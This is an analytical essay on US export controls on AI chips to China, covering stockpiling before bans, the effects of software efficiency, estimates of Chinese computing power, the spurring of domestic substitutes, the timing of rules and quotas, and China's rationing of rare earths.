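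Better software also helps American labs. Google introduced the number format that Tencent used, and Microsoft wrote the program that spread the model across chips. If a new method halves the computing power everyone needs, a lab with eight times as many chips as its rival keeps that eightfold advantage.

How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the control. Only relative computing power matters if the aim is to keep a lead, but better software steadily weakens a control meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as AI that can help design a weapon. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after two years a stock of 10,000 processors could do work that would have needed 90,000 at the start.

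Gupta and colleagues proposed that the US government give up broad chip controls and instead measure what Chinese developers can do. Officials would choose the most harmful uses of AI, design tests for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well the models do on those tests. This would give Washington a better idea of China's progress but wouldn't slow it.

### Why a stockpile may only delay the effect

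Supporters of controls reply that stocks run down. A company uses up memory and processor dies as it builds servers. Finished processors last for years, but competitors keep buying faster ones.

Suppose American labs double their computing power every year. A Chinese lab that starts level with them and can't get any more chips has half as much as they do after one year and a quarter after two. If it had doubled its stock before the ban, it would reach each of those points a year later. More generally, if the leaders' computing power doubles every T months, a stock k times as large delays the effect by

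T × log₂(k) months.

With T = 12 months, buying twice as much gains one year, but gaining three years requires buying eight times as much. Few companies could afford that much, and no supplier could deliver it within a normal buying window.

The formula assumes that the buyer gets no new supply, so it ignores the possibility that a substitute arrives before the stock loses its value. Huawei's phone business ran out of its own advanced processors in 2022 with no replacement ready. But Patel and colleagues think that a "die bank" of processor dies from TSMC supplied Huawei's AI business through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still struggling to start production. Without it, they say, Huawei would have made far fewer Ascend chips. Delaying the effect of controls by two years can therefore help the buyer a great deal, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's planned chips to remain well behind Nvidia's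 and doesn't think that more Chinese-made memory will close the gap in volume.

Controls also appear to do lasting damage to the companies they target. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared Chinese companies on the BIS Entity List with others between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, and most of the effects persisted. It had no significant effect on solvency. If stockpiles generally defeated controls, listed companies should have kept most of their business. But the data can't show whether listed companies moved work to new, unlisted ones, which could account for some of the apparent loss.

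### What Chinese developers said about shortages

In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough processors to train its models for several years, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. It also said that year that a chip shortage was limiting its cloud business because it was keeping processors for its own use. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reported that fifteen months later its president, Martin Lau, told analysts the US rule on rented computing power would probably slow development of Tencent's next model.

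In 2025, Tencent's supply of chips looked sufficient for years, but by late 2026 it was evidently much less so because the company's needs had grown much faster than its stock. Its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan, more than twice the total for 2025, though not all of that went on chips.

Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. This is better evidence than a complaint from a company seeking government help, because executives of listed companies don't usually volunteer bad news to investors. Other developers reported similar trouble. Moonshot had already paused new subscriptions in 2026 as it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. After the November rule, a person familiar with Moonshot's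 operations said that capacity inside China could not replace what the company rented abroad (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

The shortage affected training much more than everyday use. Tencent's strategy chief said the company could run its newer models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. The founder of an education company said in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few companies that build AI applications train their own models, and those that do rarely need the most powerful hardware.

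These accounts make it hard to call the controls futile, but they don't prove that the old stocks had run out. The immediate problem in November 2026 was the loss of rented chips. American companies had also become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A person quoted by The Business Times said this was partly why Z.AI's next flagship was late. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which the company says matches models about three to four times its size. If that is right, software is making up for some of the missing hardware, as Gupta and colleagues expected.

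DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. In 2025 Chinese authorities urged the company to train its R2 model on Huawei's processors, but it couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. A company without Nvidia chips couldn't have done that. Gupta said then that leading models trained on Huawei chips were "a matter of time", and by November 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship on them. Alibaba said it was using its own chips to train its next generation of models.

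### How much of China's computing power came from early buying

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use and where it came from. The table measures computing power by processing speed, in H100 equivalents.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips imported lawfully | 460,000 | 16% |
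| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The total was about 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A second analyst at ChinaTalk reached almost the same figure by working backwards from what Chinese models need. The two compared their estimates only afterwards, but both warned that the uncertainty was large. ChinaTalk later rebuilt its model and lowered its estimate of the share of rented chips to about a fifth.

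ChinaTalk's estimate can also be checked against a Chinese official's figure. In a government speech that a reader of the article pointed to, the official put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the official counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million.

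All the foreign AI chips that China had imported lawfully since 2020 therefore provided only about a sixth of its computing power, and companies would have bought many of them without any threat of a ban. But stockpiled memory also went into Huawei's processors, which account for about 700,000 H100 equivalents in the third row. Counting all of those processors along with the lawful imports, early buying contributed to at most about 41% of China's computing power, or 6% of the world's. It made a real difference to Chinese companies but did not bring their computing power close to American levels.

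This measure understates how useful the H20 is, and it leaves out stockpiled chipmaking machines, which will keep adding to China's supply.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Even if a control holds back its target for a few years, the United States may later lose its influence as a result. A company that can't buy a foreign part has a reason to develop its own, and Chinese suppliers gain customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* quotes an economist who called the November 2026 rule "great news" for Chinese chipmakers because they now had the whole home market.

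The best evidence comes from a much older rule. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods with civil and military uses when the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS had published a draft in July 2006 that covered 77 categories of product, then dropped 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

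The rule cut affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. But the firms' sales fell by only 3.4%. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They also applied for more patents in unrelated fields, which suggests that they changed their products as well as trying to copy the missing parts.

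Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm each year. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others because the researchers had supplier records only from 2014 and assumed the same links existed earlier. A firm that started making a controlled product in 2010 because of the rule would therefore count as an existing supplier.

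The main finding is also less certain under stricter tests. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. With a third method, which required a smaller sample, only some of the increases remained significant. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress, and the study does not establish whether the firms became more productive.

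The 49% figure does not apply directly to AI chips, because the 2007 rule covered a wide range of goods, many of them probably easier to replace than an advanced processor. A Chinese company that wants to match Nvidia needs a chip design, software, a foundry and high-bandwidth memory. The United States and its allies restrict the machines that foundries and memory makers need, so more research may produce a substitute much more slowly. The Chinese government had also set targets and created investment funds for domestic chips well before the 2022 controls, so some of the research would have happened anyway.

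Other findings suggest the response could be stronger for AI chips. Private firms drove the increase in patenting after 2007, and the increase was largest among firms that already held patents. Huawei fits both descriptions. Chinese AI companies are also far larger buyers than the typical importer in the study, so a successful supplier has more to gain.

The study cannot show whether a warning alone encourages research, because both groups of firms had seen their products on the 2006 draft. For the same reason, it may understate early buying. Imports of the controlled goods rose slightly faster than the comparison group's before the rule. Liu and colleagues suggest this could reflect anticipation, but firms in the comparison group had reason to stock up too.

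### The case for sudden rules, and what they cost

Buyers need time to stockpile before a rule takes effect, so the obvious remedy is to give them less warning. BIS did this with Nvidia's chips in October 2023. If the December 2024 rule on memory had taken effect immediately, it could have blocked much of Samsung's last rush of shipments.

Sellers complain that sudden rules leave them with goods they can't deliver. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government stopped its H20 sales without notice in April 2025. Nvidia had planned to ship about $130 million of H20s a day for the rest of that month, so at the same pace a 30-day grace period would have let it deliver another $3.9 billion. That would have spared Nvidia much of the loss, but it would also have given Chinese companies about 325,000 more chips, nearly as many as they had received since late January. A grace period protects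 the seller largely by letting it deliver chips that add to the buyer's stockpile. The government could instead compensate the seller, or warn it privately before it makes the chips, but a listed company may have to tell its investors, so the warning might not stay private for long.

Sudden rules also contain more mistakes. After receiving comments on its 2006 draft, BIS reviewed each product's military use, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it, and decided that nearly a quarter of the products weren't worth controlling. The process took eleven months. BIS wrote its October 2022 chip rule without public comment, and Nvidia got around it within weeks by slowing the links between its chips. Outside engineers might have spotted that weakness in a published draft, though Nvidia had no reason to point it out. BIS also had to issue corrections to its October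 2023 rules.

Companies that don't understand a new rule often stop more trade than it requires. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. But the rule allows exports with a licence and exempts qualifying American companies.

American exporters also worry about their reputation. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 73% of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of licence delays, and 55% said they had lost sales to competitors from other countries. More than a quarter reported Chinese retaliation in their sector. Only about 20 companies answered, and they were describing slow licensing rather than short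 notice. But a sudden rule probably lengthens the delays, because many companies have to apply at once.

Allied governments can't always act immediately, partly for legal reasons. Japan and the Netherlands had to write their own rules before they could restrict chipmaking machines, and Chinese imports of those machines surged in the meantime. If the United States acts alone to avoid the delay, its companies may lose sales to foreign rivals that still supply Chinese buyers.

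Regulators could avoid much of this conflict by setting separate dates for separate duties. Only three companies made high-bandwidth memory in quantity in 2024, and they could have learned within a day that they had to stop shipping it to China. Hundreds of data-centre operators need longer to work out who owns their tenants. BIS could stop shipments of a clearly defined product at once and give companies several months to set up screening and record-keeping. It already sets different dates for different parts of its rules, but in December 2024 it set the later date for the memory Chinese companies were rushing to buy.

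### Quotas, reporting and penalties for excess stocks

A regulator can also leave the buying window open but limit how much each buyer can purchase. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such limits in a plan for an international system that could halt the training of dangerous AI. An international council would sort buyers into classes and set a quota for each one. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to a global registry, and buyers would have to declare how they used their chips. Inspectors would check the declarations, and "excessive stockpiling" would lead to penalties.

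A quota limits early buying most directly. Suppose a company normally buys 1,000 processors a month and expects a ban in six months. Without a quota, it might double its orders and stockpile 6,000. If a quota limits it to 10% more than its past average, it can stockpile at most 600, unless it also sets aside some of the processors it would normally use.

The hard part of a quota is choosing the baseline, because AI companies' needs are growing so quickly that last year's purchases may be a poor guide to this year's, and new companies have no purchase history. Buyers who expect a quota have a reason to inflate their purchases before it starts. Others could split their orders among several companies, as Huawei is thought to have done when it used Sophgo to order dies from TSMC. A sales quota may also push buyers towards other sources. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed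 out that when US licences limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, no such limit applied to the chips those customers rented abroad.

Reporting costs companies less, and it would fill a serious gap in what regulators know. If Samsung had been required to report unusually large memory sales in early 2024, BIS could have seen the rush months before it published the rule. The reports would need to cover deliveries as well as orders, because buyers facing a shortage often order far more than they need. Reporting doesn't stop a rush by itself, because the regulator still has to act on the information.

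Penalties for excess stocks are the least practical of these measures for US controls on China. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't say how large a stock must be to count as excessive, and a company can always say it is saving chips for a data centre under construction. American inspectors also can't enter a Chinese warehouse without Beijing's permission. Washington's main penalty would be to refuse future sales, which would do little to deter a buyer that already expects a total ban.

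Barnett warns that governments expecting an international ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand so they could keep working on it in secret. He thinks tracking new chips at the few factories that make them is much easier than finding chips already sold. A registry would therefore have to start well before any ban.

### China's limits on rare-earth stockpiles

China has already used this kind of rationing against foreign buyers. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in electric motor magnets and many weapons. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to US tariffs. Many foreign companies had kept only small stocks because supplies had long been stable, according to Trivium China's *Beijing warns against foreign stockpiling of REEs* (2025), so they had good reason to build larger ones.

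That August, the Financial Times reported in *China cracks down on foreign companies stockpiling rare earths* that Beijing had warned companies they would face shortages if they built up large inventories. One of its unnamed sources said officials were limiting the amounts they approved in order to keep supply as a source of leverage. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and China's commerce ministry did not comment (Shah, 2025, *China warns Western companies against stockpiling rare earths, FT reports*).

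A US-China Business Council report, quoted in the same Financial Times article, also found that Chinese officials gave extra scrutiny to orders above a company's historical average. By June 2026 China was issuing one-year general licences based on each company's past shipments, with strict quarterly limits, according to The Deep Dive's *China's Rare Earth Controls Leave US Firms Scrambling for Alternatives*. A company with a licence for 100 tonnes a year might receive 25 tonnes a quarter. If its factories use all of that, it can't build a stockpile.

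Rationing has preserved China's leverage so far, but it hasn't stopped customers from looking for other suppliers. Of 38 affected companies in a survey from early 2026, 29% were actively moving to suppliers outside China, according to The Standard's *US business group says some critical minerals are nearly unobtainable from China*. Preventing stockpiles may even make the search more urgent, because customers with small stocks have less time to wait for a substitute.

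China could ration its exports because every shipment already needed a licence. BIS could copy this with a two-stage rule. On the first day it would require licences for a product but approve sales up to each buyer's past volume. It could then take comments for several months before deciding whether to ban the product. Companies would have time to point out mistakes, and buyers would have little chance to stockpile. But BIS has struggled to approve ordinary orders quickly under its existing rules, and if it couldn't do so under this one, the first stage would amount to a sudden ban.
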